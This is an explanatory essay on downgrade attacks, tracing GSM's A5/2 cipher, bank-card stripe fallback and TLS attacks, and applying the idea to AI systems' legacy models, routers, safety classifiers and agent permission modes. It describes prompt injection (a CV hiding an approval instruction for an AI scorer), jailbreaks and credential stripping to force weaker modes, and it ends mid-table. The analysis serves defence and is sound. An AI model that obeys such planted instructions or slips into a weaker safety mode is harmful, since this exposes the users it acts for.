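# Downgrade attacks on AI systems: can an attacker force a weaker model or safety setting that no user chose?

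## What a downgrade attack is

In a downgrade attack, the attacker makes a system use an older or weaker option that it still supports, then attacks that option instead of the system's best protection. The idea comes from the study of encrypted communication. The best-known lesson comes from GSM, the second-generation mobile phone standard, where a weak cipher kept in handsets endangered calls made with stronger ones. AI systems have weaker options too. Providers keep old models running after new ones have replaced them, and some AI agents have settings that let them act without asking anyone. Can a weak option harm legitimate users who never select it?

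A mode is one of the configurations a system can run in, such as a cipher, a model version or a permission setting. Negotiation is the exchange or rule that determines which mode the system uses. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) studies how two computers agree on encryption keys. It describes a downgrade attack as one in which someone on the network interferes with the negotiation, and both sides end up in a mode "weaker than the one they would have used on their own".

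A downgrade attack requires a better mode that the legitimate parties would have used without the attacker's interference. A system with a single, bad mode is insecure, but nobody can downgrade it. A user who freely picks a weak mode may have chosen poorly, but no attack has taken place. A system's downgrade surface is the set of weaker modes that it still supports and that an attacker can cause it to use.

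### A bank card with two modes

Most bank cards have both a chip and a magnetic stripe. The chip produces a new code for every payment, which the bank checks. The stripe holds fixed data, which a thief can copy onto another card. A payment terminal uses the chip if it can read it, and otherwise may switch to the stripe. The stripe is then a fallback, the mode a system uses when its first choice fails, is refused or is unavailable.

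Visa's *No Fallback*, a notice about a 2017 rule change in Canada, explains how this helps a fraudster. Chips rarely fail by themselves, but a fraudster can make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. The terminal cannot read the chip, so it falls back to the stripe. The fraudster can then charge the real cardholder's account, even if the cardholder has not swiped a card in years. So, at least for bank cards, a mode that users never select can harm them.

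From October 14, 2017, Visa required the banks that issue its Canadian chip cards to decline a swiped payment at any Canadian terminal that could have read the chip. In engineering terms, the old system failed open (it continued without a check that did not run), and the new one fails closed (it stops until the check has run). As a result, honest customers with broken chips have to find another way to pay. The rule left the stripe on the card, but blocking the fallback from chip to stripe was enough to stop this particular fraud.

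The cardholder could not have fixed this alone by always using the chip. The same holds for encrypted connections. In *What's in a Downgrade?*, a classification of attacks on web encryption, Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018) point out that a downgrade can succeed even when only one of the two parties supports the weak choice.

### Why systems keep weak modes

If the weak mode is the problem, the obvious remedy is to remove it. There are decent reasons why this takes so long.

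One reason is old equipment. Krebs on Security (2020), a security news site, attributed the stripe's survival mainly to backward compatibility, the ability of new things to work with old ones, because many merchants, particularly in the United States, had not fully installed chip readers. Chips now handle almost all face-to-face card payments worldwide, yet Hyman (2026), in *Swiping left on magnetic stripes*, Mastercard's own account of the phase-out, says the company's credit and debit cards will not all be free of the stripe until 2033. Some cash machines still need the stripe to start a transaction, and American terminals must keep it as an option. Replacing terminals is expensive, but a terminal without a swipe reader is simpler and cheaper, which is one reason merchants want the requirement gone.

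Availability is another reason. Many email servers try to encrypt a connection and, if the attempt fails for any reason, send the message unencrypted. Alashwali and Rasmussen describe this as favouring functionality over security. This is probably the right trade-off for most senders on most days, since the message arrives and nobody is listening, but an attacker can make the encryption attempt fail.

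Some customers also depend on old behaviour. This matters more for AI than for payment cards, because a new model can answer the same request differently, and a business may have built a process around the old answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lets administrators of company and university accounts switch on older models during a transition period if a workflow still needs them (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

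Having several modes can also be good for security. A single fixed mode rules out downgrades, but it leaves users with no alternative when that mode breaks. Bhargavan and colleagues note that when researchers found flaws in web encryption, network operators switched off the weak algorithms and versions, which they could do only because the protocol supported others. Where a protocol lacks this flexibility, developers tend to improvise it, for example by trying one version after another until a connection works, and these fallbacks create their own risks.

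### The parts of an AI system that have modes

A chatbot usually consists of several components, most of which can run in more than one mode, although it looks like a single system to the person using it.

The AI systems discussed here are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Providers replace their models often, and an older version that stays available after a newer one becomes the default is called a legacy model. Developers can sometimes still use a model that has been described as "retired". OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* announced that GPT-4o had left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but would remain available through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models.

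Many services run several models and use a router to decide which one answers each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, published in August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over, which is a fallback in the same sense as the swipe. The router is the closest thing in an AI system to negotiation between two computers, but the resemblance is loose, because the computers compare lists of what each supports, while a router classifies requests by their content and can misclassify them.

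A safety classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block or redirect a request. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes such classifiers as a useful extra layer in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but warns that attackers can target them too and that they may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. The broader term "guardrail" covers any check outside the main model that can stop a request, an output or an action, including a plain rule that blocks certain file deletions. A guardrail can be on or off, strict or loose, and someone has to decide what the system does when the guardrail returns no result.

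The last component is the permission mode, which sets what an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or running programs, may do without asking a person. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has modes ranging from one that asks before most consequential actions to one that skips nearly all checks. In between is a mode in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. People have reason to want the looser modes because, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, someone who must approve every step cannot start a long job and walk away. Asking first was the default when Anthropic introduced the reviewed mode, but by November 2026 the company had made the reviewed mode the usual starting point for interactive sessions.

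Claude Code also has a fallback that leads to a more cautious setting. If the reviewed mode is selected but unavailable, the session starts in the mode that asks a person. A fallback is part of the downgrade surface only if it leads to a weaker model or safety setting.

### Three attackers

The classic attacker is the man in the middle, who can read, change, insert or drop messages between two parties on a network. AI agents, like any other networked software, are exposed to this attacker because they exchange messages with tools and with one another. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run on the OpenClaw software, lists the risk of protocol downgrade, in which an adversary pushes the communication between agents into a less secure configuration.

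*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes a security extension for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The extension has three modes for handling tool servers that lack the new credentials: one rejects them, one asks the user about them, and one, the default during migration, accepts them with a warning. An attacker could strip the credentials from messages to make an up-to-date server look like an old one. This is very close to the GSM pattern, in which an attacker exploits a weak mode kept for old equipment by making new equipment look old. As a defense, the paper proposes that the client remember which servers have presented credentials before and warn the user if a server stops doing so. This depends on the user responding well to the warning, and it cannot help on a first connection, when the client has no record of the server.

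A second kind of attacker has no position on the network and instead plants text that the system will later read, in a web page, an email or a document. This technique is called prompt injection, and the planted text is meant to be taken as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI scoring system to approve the application. He explains that this works because a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It receives one stretch of text and predicts what follows. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, but he doubts that they will ever eliminate the problem the way programmers largely eliminated SQL injection, an older attack on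 databases.

A planted instruction counts as a downgrade attack only if it changes the mode the system runs in. Most prompt injection has other aims, such as obtaining private data. Prompt injection has the same victim as a man-in-the-middle attack. NIST observes that the person harmed is in many cases the system's primary user, who only asked for help with a document.

The third attacker is the user, who may look for a model or setting that will help with something the provider forbids. Getting a model to break its safety rules is usually called a jailbreak. NIST also classes some of these attempts as "direct prompt injection", but they differ from injection through planted text because the user wants the weaker mode. The man in the middle and the planter of text both act against a legitimate user, as the attacker does in GSM.

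It is debatable whether that should count as a downgrade attack. If the provider is one of the legitimate parties, the definition fits a user who tricks a router into sending a request to a model the provider didn't intend to handle it, because the user has overridden the provider's choice. Often, though, the user needs no trick because the provider still offers the older model, which an administrator can switch on or a developer can call through the API. Nobody has forced a downgrade in that case, and the question is whether the provider should offer that model with that level of protection. The remedies also differ. A notice that the system has changed modes helps a person whose connection or documents an attacker has tampered with, but it does nothing to stop a user who wanted the change.

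Surveys of AI security list many other attackers. For instance, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes people who supply bad training data and people who tamper with a model's files before anyone installs it. Those attackers make a mode worse, whereas a downgrade attacker changes which mode runs without altering the modes themselves.

### Less capable and less protected

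A weak cipher is one that does a poor job of keeping messages secret. For an AI system, "weak" has two meanings, and a system can be weak in one sense but not the other.

A less capable model writes worse code, makes more mistakes in long arguments, and is less useful to somebody planning harm, but it is not necessarily easier to attack. A less protected configuration is a model or setting that is easier to misuse or hijack, whatever its capability. The small models that took over in ChatGPT when a user reached a limit were less capable, but their size alone does not determine how well they refused dangerous requests. An agent switched from a mode that asks first to one that skips the checks keeps the same model and capabilities but loses the protection of those checks.

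An old model can still have current protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* notes that legacy models may still route requests automatically for safety features. With Anthropic, some protection does depend on the model's age. Claude Code does not offer its reviewed mode, which includes review by a second model, with older models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. By default, a person who chooses one of those gets requests for approval instead, which is arguably stricter.

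The distinction also affects the three attackers differently. Someone who wants a model's help with a difficult and dangerous project needs capability, so an old model with poor protection may be of little use. Someone who wants to hijack another person's agent only needs a model that can carry out a short instruction, and the damage then depends mostly on what the agent can access. David C describes the worst case of prompt injection as whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. A drop in capability therefore protects against misuse better than it protects the owner of an agent with access to an email account.

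## The weak cipher in GSM phones, 1987 to 2026

Anyone who broke the weak cipher in GSM phones learned a key that the phone also used with stronger ciphers, and could then decrypt calls that had never used the weak one. In this respect the cipher was worse than the magnetic stripe on a bank card, which let a thief avoid the chip but did not reveal the secret inside it.

### How GSM encrypts a call

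Engineers developed GSM in the late 1980s, and the first networks opened in the early 1990s. The designers aimed only to make a mobile call about as private as a call on a fixed line. Barkan, Biham and Keller, in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*, attribute this limited goal to the politics of the time, which did not allow civilians to use strong cryptography. GSM therefore encrypts only the radio link between the phone and the base station, the mast and equipment that connect the phone to the network.

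The protection depends on a secret number, Ki, which the operator stores both in the customer's SIM card and in its own authentication centre. Ki never travels over the air. A call normally starts like this:

1. The phone identifies itself and sends a list of the ciphers it supports.
2. The network sends a random 128-bit number, RAND, as a challenge.
3. The SIM combines RAND with Ki to compute a response, SRES = A3(Ki, RAND), and a session key, Kc = A8(Ki, RAND).
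4. The phone sends back SRES. The network compares it with the value it expects, and a match shows that the phone holds the right SIM.
5. The network picks a cipher from the phone's list and tells the phone to start encrypting with it, using Kc.

A3 and A8 are one-way functions, so someone who records the challenge and the response should not be able to work back to Ki. The ciphers are A5/1, the original, A5/2, the weak one, and A5/3, a stronger one added in 2002. A5/0 means no encryption. Neither formula in step 3 uses the choice of cipher as an input, so Kc is the same whichever cipher the network picks.

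The exchange has other gaps. Nothing protects the list of ciphers, so an attacker can alter it on its way to the network. Only the phone has to prove its identity, so a false base station can pose as a real one. The network may also skip the challenge, and the phone then reuses the key from its previous call.

Patel (2004), in *Eavesdropping without breaking the GSM encryption algorithm*, explains why the designers had the network check the phone but not the phone check the network. The network had to check the phone to prevent people from stealing service. A false base station might get a phone to connect, but without Kc its operator could neither understand the phone's messages nor send meaningful ones back. This reasoning holds only if every cipher the phone accepts keeps Kc secret.

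### Why GSM had a weaker cipher

A5/2 exists because of export controls. The history is in *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) from ETSI, the European standards body whose experts designed the cipher. The earlier cipher, A5/1, dated from 1988/9 and suited the operators that had signed up to GSM by then. As operators elsewhere began to join, they ran into various countries' restrictions on exporting encryption, so the GSM operators' association decided to commission a second cipher that the authorities would allow to be exported.

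The association's policy of March 1993 determined which cipher operators could use based on their country. Operators could use A5/1 if their country was a member of CEPT, the European conference of postal and telecommunications administrations, or a full member of COCOM, through which Western governments coordinated their export embargoes. Other operators would get A5/2. Most countries under a COCOM embargo could not have GSM at all, though some might qualify for a version with its encryption irreversibly disabled.

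Sources disagree on when A5/2 was designed. Welte (2010), in *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm*, dates the design to the late 1980s and describes a plan to sell A5/2 equipment to the Eastern bloc. ETSI is the better source because its own experts designed the cipher. They started in November 1992 and delivered the specification on March 31, 1993, ahead of a May deadline, because the need had become more urgent. Welte's date fits A5/1, but the date of that cipher is not quite settled either. *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004), a paper from the operators' association under its later name, GSMA, puts the development of the original cipher in 1987.

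ETSI's experts had to design a cipher that made a call at least as hard to overhear as one on an ordinary telephone line and that several countries' export rules would permit. They allotted 6.5 person-months to the design and 9.25 to the evaluation. In their mathematical analysis, they found no basis for a practical eavesdropping attack. Six national authorities confirmed that the cipher was suitable under the policy, and its specification stayed confidential.

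Under the policy, an operator could install only the cipher appropriate to its country in its base stations, but future phones were to support A5/1, A5/2 and no encryption. This made sense for roaming, since a customer from Paris would want her phone to work in a country that used A5/2. But her phone would also support A5/2 in Paris, where her own operator used A5/1, even if she never went abroad.

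It is hard to tell how widely the weak cipher, A5/2, was used. Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2001) wrote that about 130 million customers used A5/1 and another 100 million used A5/2. Lucky Green, who helped analyse A5/2 in 1999, wrote that it encrypted most GSM voice traffic worldwide (quoted in Gilmore, 1999). In May 2004 GSMA wrote that the majority of operators used it. The same month, *LS on removal of A5/2 from handsets* (2004), a letter from 3GPP, which had taken over the GSM specifications, repeated most of GSMA's text but changed "the majority of" to "some". GSMA and Biryukov and colleagues may both be right, because a majority of operators can serve a minority of customers, but Green's claim about traffic is harder to reconcile with the customer figures.

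### The attacks of 1999 and 2003

The design stayed secret for about six years. In 1999 Marc Briceno reverse-engineered A5/1 and A5/2 from a phone, and Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green broke A5/2 immediately afterwards. Their method took almost no computing, but the attacker had to know the unencrypted contents of two short pieces of the transmission about six seconds apart, which an eavesdropper usually doesn't know. In *Global System for Mobile Communications*, an abstract for a talk at Stanford, Briceno and Goldberg (1999) blamed the weaknesses of the GSM algorithms on the process the operators' association had used to design them.

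In *Re: Code breakers crack GSM cellphone encryption* (2003), a post to a cryptography mailing list, Wagner later estimated that A5/2 was about as strong as DES, an older standard cipher, with a 17-bit key, and A5/1 about as strong as DES with a 40-bit key, though both ciphers nominally used 64-bit keys. A 17-bit key has about 131,000 possible values and a 40-bit key about 1.1 trillion, so on this estimate A5/1 took about eight million times as much work to break.

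He also criticised ETSI for a report that, as he remembered it, claimed years of analysis without finding a mathematical weakness. The published report says months, and limits its conclusion to practical eavesdropping attacks. Even that narrower conclusion fails, because Barkan and colleagues produced such an attack. They presented it at a conference in August 2003 and published an extended journal version in 2008.

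Their main advance was to break the cipher without knowing anything about the call. An A5 cipher turns the key and a public frame number into a string of bits, the keystream, and combines it with the message one bit at a time. If m is a message bit and k the matching keystream bit, the phone transmits c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Someone who has only c cannot normally work out m or k.

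GSM, however, adds error-correcting bits to the message before encrypting it, so that the receiver can repair damage from a bad signal. These bits create fixed relationships within the message. If the code guarantees that m₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ m₃ = 0, then c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ c₃ = k₁ ⊕ k₂ ⊕ k₃, and an eavesdropper learns something about the keystream without knowing any of the conversation. A few dozen milliseconds of encrypted speech contain enough of these relationships to recover the internal state of A5/2 and then the key. After a one-time preparation of a few hours, a personal computer of the time could do this in less than a second. Encrypting first and adding error correction afterwards, as is usual, would have prevented this attack.

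The same idea worked against A5/1 but took far more computing. In one version, 2,800 PCs had to spend a year on preparation and fill about 200 hard disks of 250 gigabytes each. A single PC could then find the key in about 13 minutes from about three and a half minutes of a recorded call. With ten minutes of a call, 930 PCs were enough for the preparation, and finding the key took about a minute and a half. Barkan and colleagues judged this feasible for a medium-sized organisation. A smaller attacker could get at A5/1 calls with far fewer resources by going through A5/2.

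### One key for every cipher

The simplest way to do that is to change the list of ciphers that the phone sends in step 1, so that the phone appears to support only A5/2. The network then has to choose between A5/2 and no encryption. An operator can stop this downgrade attack by dropping the call when a phone appears to lack A5/1, which every phone should support.

In the more serious attacks, the real network still uses the cipher it chose. The attacker runs a false base station, which the phone connects to as if it were the real network. When the real network sends its challenge, the attacker passes it on to the phone, and the SIM computes the response and Kc. The false base station then commands the phone to encrypt with A5/2. The phone sends an encrypted acknowledgement, from which the attacker recovers Kc. The attacker then returns the phone's response to the real network and uses Kc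 to continue in A5/1 or A5/3, whichever the network chose.

The real network has authenticated a genuine SIM and negotiated a strong cipher, so it shows almost no sign of the attack. The attack delays the phone's answer to the network's challenge by less than a second, and the GSM standard allows 12 seconds. The flaw, as Wagner summarised it, is that the derivation of the session key does not depend on the cipher, so an attacker who learns the key from A5/2 can also use it for A5/1 and A5/3.

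The flaw also exposes past calls. The network sends RAND unencrypted, so someone who records a call encrypted only with A5/1 can record its RAND too. Later, perhaps years later and in another country, a false base station can send the phone the same RAND without involving the real network. The SIM has the same Ki, so it computes the same Kc. The phone then encrypts its acknowledgement with A5/2, which lets the attacker recover Kc and decrypt the recording.

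A call could therefore be unsafe if the phone would use A5/2 when a base station ordered it to, whatever cipher the operator preferred or both ends had actually used. Even if a European operator refused to install A5/2 anywhere, its customers would still be exposed through their handsets. Customers had no say in which cipher their phones used.

Besides eavesdropping, an attacker with Kc could take over a call already in progress, alter text messages, or make calls billed to the victim. An attacker who just wants free calls can use any vulnerable phone within range. Barkan and colleagues also showed that mobile internet traffic was at risk, because GPRS, the data service built on GSM, derived its keys in the same way.

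In 2004, GSMA called the attack feasible but "technically complex and expensive", while Barkan and colleagues wrote that a false base station was cheap and easy to build from off-the-shelf equipment. Both agreed that an attacker had to transmit, which makes them more likely to be detected than someone who only listens. The industry took the paper seriously enough to set up a joint group to look for countermeasures.

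### Detection, key separation or removal

Some of the work began in July 2003, a month before the conference, when Vodafone's *Cipher key separation for A/Gb security enhancements* (2003) warned 3GPP's security group that an attacker could undermine A5/3 because it used the same keys as A5/1 and A5/2. By May 2004 the group had four serious proposals, which Vodafone's *Evaluations of mechanisms to protect against Barkan-Biham-Keller attack* (2004) compared.

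One countermeasure, which Wary proposed in *Another Countermeasure for the Barkan-Biham-Keller Attack on A5/2*, was for the network to detect attacks by timing each phone's replies. On the French operator SFR's network, authentication and the start of encryption took 1.37 seconds on average, and Wary calculated that an attack would add at least 1.5 seconds. SFR tested an alarm for connections that took 1.72 seconds longer than average. It flagged none of 5,699 connections on one manufacturer's equipment and 57 of 6,863 on another's, or just under 1%, presumably all false alarms. Wary suggested asking flagged phones to authenticate again.

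The alarm's main advantage was that phones did not have to change. But it assumed that the attacker's computer needed a full second, and computers get faster. Vodafone added that the timings varied between manufacturers and could change over the years. The alarm also did nothing against eavesdropping. With a recorded call, for example, the phone talks only to the false base station, so the real network has no delay to measure.

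One of two proposals dealing with the keys, the "special RAND", would use part of the random challenge to specify which ciphers could use the resulting key. The phone would refuse to use the key with any other cipher. In Vodafone's example, which built on a suggestion from France Telecom, the first 32 bits would mark the challenge as special and the next 16 would list the permitted ciphers. That would leave 80 of the 128 bits random, which ETSI's experts considered more than enough.

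An attacker who stripped out the permissions would get a different key, because the SIM computes Kc from the whole of RAND, and that key would not decrypt the call the attacker wants to read. The customer's own operator could introduce the scheme without waiting for any other operator. But it would need to know which ciphers every foreign partner used, and a mistake in that table could make calls fail.

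The other key proposal was to authenticate the network's order to start encrypting, so that a phone could tell whether the order was genuine. Web encryption later protected its own negotiation in a broadly similar way. This proposal was the most thorough of the four and the hardest to introduce. An upgraded phone would have to reject every unauthenticated order, because otherwise a false base station could pose as a network that had not yet upgraded. Every network the phone might visit therefore had to upgrade before anyone could sell the first such phone.

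The last proposal was simply to remove A5/2 from phones. Vodafone's comparison came out roughly as follows.

| Countermeasure | Stops eavesdropping through A5/2? | Stops call theft through A5/2? | Helps if another cipher breaks? | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing A5/2 | Yes, for each changed phone | Only once nearly all phones have changed | No | Some foreign networks must change |
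| Timing the replies | No | Yes, immediately | Against call theft only | Nothing |
| Special RAND | Yes, for each changed phone | Only once nearly all phones have changed | Yes | Nothing |
| Authenticated cipher order | Yes, for each changed phone | Only once nearly all phones have changed | Yes | All visited networks must upgrade |

Nobody in these papers argued for keeping A5/2, but they disagreed about what else was needed. Vodafone wanted removal and timing in the short term, then the authenticated order. Orange and Nokia preferred the special RAND. In *Analyse of the countermeasures to Barkan-Biham-Keller attack* (2004), they doubted that every operator would pay for such a large upgrade, especially since operators in some countries didn't encrypt calls at all. They also argued that removal alone would make A5/1, or the weakest GPRS cipher, the next target, and that introducing A5/3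 without separate keys would be "meaningless".

GSMA had also wanted separate keys. In 2003 its security group asked for them to be introduced together with A5/3, with Release 6 of the specifications as an absolute deadline. Orange and Nokia's *Key separation mechanism in GSM/GPRS* (2004) reports that by October 2004 the 3GPP group had postponed the work to Release 7. As of October 2013, 3GPP's list of changes to the GSM security specification had no entry for the special RAND or the authenticated order. The industry chose the easiest option, which protected against the recent attack but didn't fix the flaw that made it possible.

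In 2004, Patel pointed out another limit of removing the weak cipher. A phone cannot check a base station's identity, so an attacker can get it to repeat a keystream from an earlier call whose contents the attacker knows, even if every cipher is strong.

### Four years to remove it

In May 2004, GSMA proposed phasing out A5/2 by the end of 2005. It had settled the export question, so operators using A5/2 could now get A5/1. It expected the change to require a minor software upgrade in the networks and cause no difficulty for phone makers. That same month, 3GPP's security group agreed that Release 6 phones should support only A5/0, A5/1 and A5/3. The plan was sensible, and the deadline seems reasonable on paper.

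Progress then slowed. Osmocom, an open-source mobile software project, compiled a timeline from meeting reports, *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithm support*. It shows that in July 2006 some manufacturers were still reluctant to remove the cipher because some operators still used it. The operators who needed persuading were mainly in North America. Welte, who researched the timeline, found this strange because American operators should have had access to A5/1 all along. The reports don't include the operators' names or reasons, so it is hard to tell whether they faced a technical obstacle or just didn't want to spend the money.

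Phone makers and network operators were each waiting for the other to act. If phone makers removed A5/2 first, their phones would have no cipher in common with some networks and would have to make calls without encryption. As long as operators delayed their upgrades, phone makers had a reason to keep A5/2. In September 2006 the GSMA tried to break this deadlock by arguing that A5/2 offered no more protection than A5/0, which is no encryption at all, so a network that had not upgraded would do better to use A5/0.

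This was probably right, even though it sounds perverse. An attacker can listen to an unencrypted call, but when a phone encrypts with A5/2, the attacker can also recover a key that may decrypt other calls. Networks with A5/2 already had to accept unencrypted phones, because the earliest GSM phones supported only A5/1 and A5/0 (no encryption).

The same statement is less impressive on informing customers. Some phones display a warning when a call is not encrypted. GSMA recorded a concern that the warning would alarm people, and noted that operators could turn it off through a setting on the SIM.

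3GPP's records show how the rule itself hardened:

- In March 2006 it approved a recommendation that new phones should not support A5/2, which applied to two older releases of the specification.
- In late 2006 its security group agreed to remove A5/2 from new phones under those releases, but the plenary meeting above it rejected the change.
- In September 2007 the plenary approved a ban.

At a meeting in London in July 2006, manufacturers pledged to support withdrawal by the end of that year. GSMA issued an internal closure report around July 2007 and reported very good progress in moving operators to A5/1.

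This took about four years from the paper by Barkan and colleagues, or eight by Welte's count, which starts with the first break in 1999. Four is perhaps the fairer figure for the downgrade problem, since the 1999 attack concerned calls that used A5/2 and the danger to everyone else became clear only in 2003. That is still a long time for a change that GSMA had described as a matter of software, and a ban in the specifications did not change the handsets already in use. Nobody could switch those handsets off from a central server, as an AI company can with a model it hosts.

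### A5/3 repeats the problem

Welte's main complaint in 2010 was that the industry had removed one weak cipher but kept the shared key derivation that made it dangerous. Because A5/3 derived its key the same way as its predecessors, once A5/1 became breakable, an attacker could order a phone to use A5/1, recover the key, and read traffic that A5/3 had protected. Barkan and colleagues had used the same method against A5/1 calls.

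According to eWeek's *Mobile Phone Encryption Crack Downplayed by GSMA*, A5/1 encrypted 80% of mobile calls worldwide, and in December 2009 the cryptographer Karsten Nohl announced that he had two terabytes of tables for finding its keys. In an undated statement on reports like this, GSMA said that no published research had yet led to a practical capability to attack A5/1 on live commercial networks.

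Welte's argument doesn't depend on whether GSMA was right about live interception. An attacker who wants to decrypt a recorded A5/3 call needs an A5/1 reply from the phone, but can take as long as necessary to break it, so even slow attacks are useful. Barkan and colleagues had warned about this attack and recommended that A5/3 use keys unrelated to those for A5/1 and A5/2.

The delay in deploying A5/3 made the problem worse. Its specification came out in May 2002, and the initial target for phones and networks was October 2004. In May 2007 GSMA's security group complained that there was "virtually no support" for it. Osmocom's timeline dates the first successful trial on a live network to November 2009, in Switzerland, with ten handsets from seven manufacturers. For most of that decade, the industry had no widely deployed replacement if A5/1 failed. It also could not easily have installed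 one, because GSMA was only beginning in 2009 to discuss requiring networks to accept new ciphers without new hardware.

The next cipher, A5/4, was partly an exception. 3GPP added it to the specification in 2009 as part of a move to 128-bit encryption, and its working group discussed a new way to derive the longer key. GPRS had a similar problem to A5/2, on a smaller scale. Orange and Nokia had named its weakest cipher, GEA1, as a likely next target in 2004, and 3GPP agreed to prohibit it in new phones in 2013.

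### Falling back to 2G today

From 3G on, mobile networks must also prove their identity to the phone. But most phones can still connect to 2G, the generation that GSM belongs to, and they fall back to it when they find nothing better. The attacker's goal has therefore changed since 2003, from making a phone use a weaker cipher within GSM to making a 4G or 5G phone use GSM.

Whether a phone needs 2G depends on where it is. AT&T closed its American 2G network in 2017, while Britain's operators have agreed to close theirs by 2033. Old alarms, meters and the emergency-call systems in many European cars still rely on 2G, much as old equipment kept the magnetic stripe in use. The standards also remain in force. ETSI published a new edition of its evaluation report on A5/3, *Specification of the A5/3 encryption algorithms for GSM and ECSD* (October 2025). The new edition may be routine, and it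 is weak evidence of how many calls still use the cipher.

A phone can fall back to 2G even where its operator has shut down its 2G network, if someone else supplies the signal. Fraudsters now do this with portable false base stations known as SMS blasters. As Google described in 2024, the device imitates a modern network just long enough to push nearby phones down to 2G, then sends them fraudulent texts. These never pass through the operator's network, so its spam filters cannot catch them. The fraudster doesn't need to know any phone numbers, and doesn't have to break a cipher because a 2G base station can turn off encryption, as it could in 1993.

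Phone makers have responded by letting users refuse 2G. Google added a switch for this in Android 12 in 2021, on phones whose hardware supports it, and Android 14 added an option to refuse unencrypted connections. Android 16, released in 2025, includes 2G protection in its Advanced Protection mode. Since iOS 17 in 2023, iPhones have turned off 2G in Lockdown Mode, a group of restrictions for people who expect targeted attacks.

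These switches act on the phone, the end of the connection that mattered in 2003, so they don't need operators' cooperation. Users who turn off 2G lose coverage in places that have nothing else, although Android still allows 2G for emergency calls. The larger weakness is that all of the switches were introduced as optional settings. A person who has never heard of 2G is unlikely to look for the setting, and her phone will keep accepting a network she has no reason to use.

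## Web encryption and the definition of downgrade security, 1995 to 2021

Export rules also put weak ciphers into web browsers and servers, where some of them outlasted the rules by about fifteen years. Browsers and servers used these ciphers in TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts connections to websites whose addresses begin with "https". Researchers can scan the whole internet and count the servers that still accept a weak mode, so the evidence is much better than for GSM. They have also defined mathematically what it means for a protocol to resist a downgrade.

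### Why servers kept old ciphers

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The browser sends the newest version it supports and a list of cipher suites, which are sets of algorithms for agreeing on keys, encrypting data and detecting changes. The server picks a version and a suite, and sends a certificate that ties its public key to the site's name. The two sides then agree on secret keys. Finally, each side sends a "finished" message with a code computed from the new keys and all the handshake messages it has sent and received so far. If a man in the middle has altered the list of suites, the codes should not match, and the connection ends.

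TLS was called SSL until 1999. SSL 2.0, released in 1995, did not protect the handshake in this way. Alashwali and Rasmussen describe how an attacker could cut the browser's list down to the weakest suite without either side noticing. SSL 3.0 added the check in 1996, but if a server still accepted SSL 2.0, an attacker could change the version number in the browser's first message so that the connection used SSL 2.0 instead.

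SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 also included "export-grade" suites to satisfy American law. These limited public keys to 512 bits and the keys that encrypt the data to 40 bits. TLS 1.1 dropped them in 2006, but a lot of software continued to support them.

This was partly deliberate. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) says that server operators were conventionally advised to support every cipher for compatibility. The news site CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reports that security professionals also saw no threat in a server's support for the old SSL 2.0 protocol, because modern browsers wouldn't use it.

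There was a reasonable argument for this. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) explains that the handshake should settle on the strongest mode that both sides support. A browser that accepts only strong settings should therefore be safe, whatever else the server supports. But between 2014 and 2016, researchers published four attacks that each got around the handshake's protection in a different way.

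### POODLE and the browsers' fallback

In October 2014, Möller, Duong and Kotowicz of Google published *This POODLE Bites*, which described an attack on SSL 3.0, a protocol then nearly 18 years old. They note that the handshake authenticates the choice of version, so two up-to-date parties would normally use the latest version they share. The attack exploited how browsers responded when a handshake failed.

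Some servers had bugs that made them break off a connection when a browser offered a newer version of the encryption protocol. Browsers worked around this by retrying with older versions, going down as far as SSL 3.0. An attacker on the network could make the first attempts fail by dropping messages. The browser itself would then offer SSL 3.0, and the final check would pass because nobody had altered that handshake. A flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads its data then let the attacker decrypt parts of the connection, such as the cookies that keep a user logged in.

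This is the same trick as damaging the chip on a counterfeit bank card. Google's announcement, *This POODLE bites* (2014), describes support for SSL 3.0 as widespread and says nearly all browsers had it, but doesn't give the share of servers affected.

### FREAK and the keys that browsers should have refused

The FREAK attack, published on March 3, 2015, used export-grade RSA. In RSA, the browser encrypts a secret with the server's public key, and anyone who can factor a large number in that key can read the secret. An export key had 512 bits, while an ordinary RSA key at the time had 2,048.

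The attacker changed the browser's request from ordinary RSA to export RSA, then changed the server's reply back to ordinary RSA to hide the switch from the browser. The server sent a temporary 512-bit key. A browser that requested ordinary RSA should reject such a key, but a bug made many browsers accept it. After factoring the key, the attacker could read the connection and forge the "finished" messages.

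Adrian put the cost of factoring a server's export key at about $100. In his blog post *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the attacker did not have to factor the key quickly, because generating RSA keys takes a lot of computation and servers therefore reused the ones they had.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see which servers accepted export RSA:

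| Servers accepting export RSA | March 3, 2015 | March 10, 2015 |
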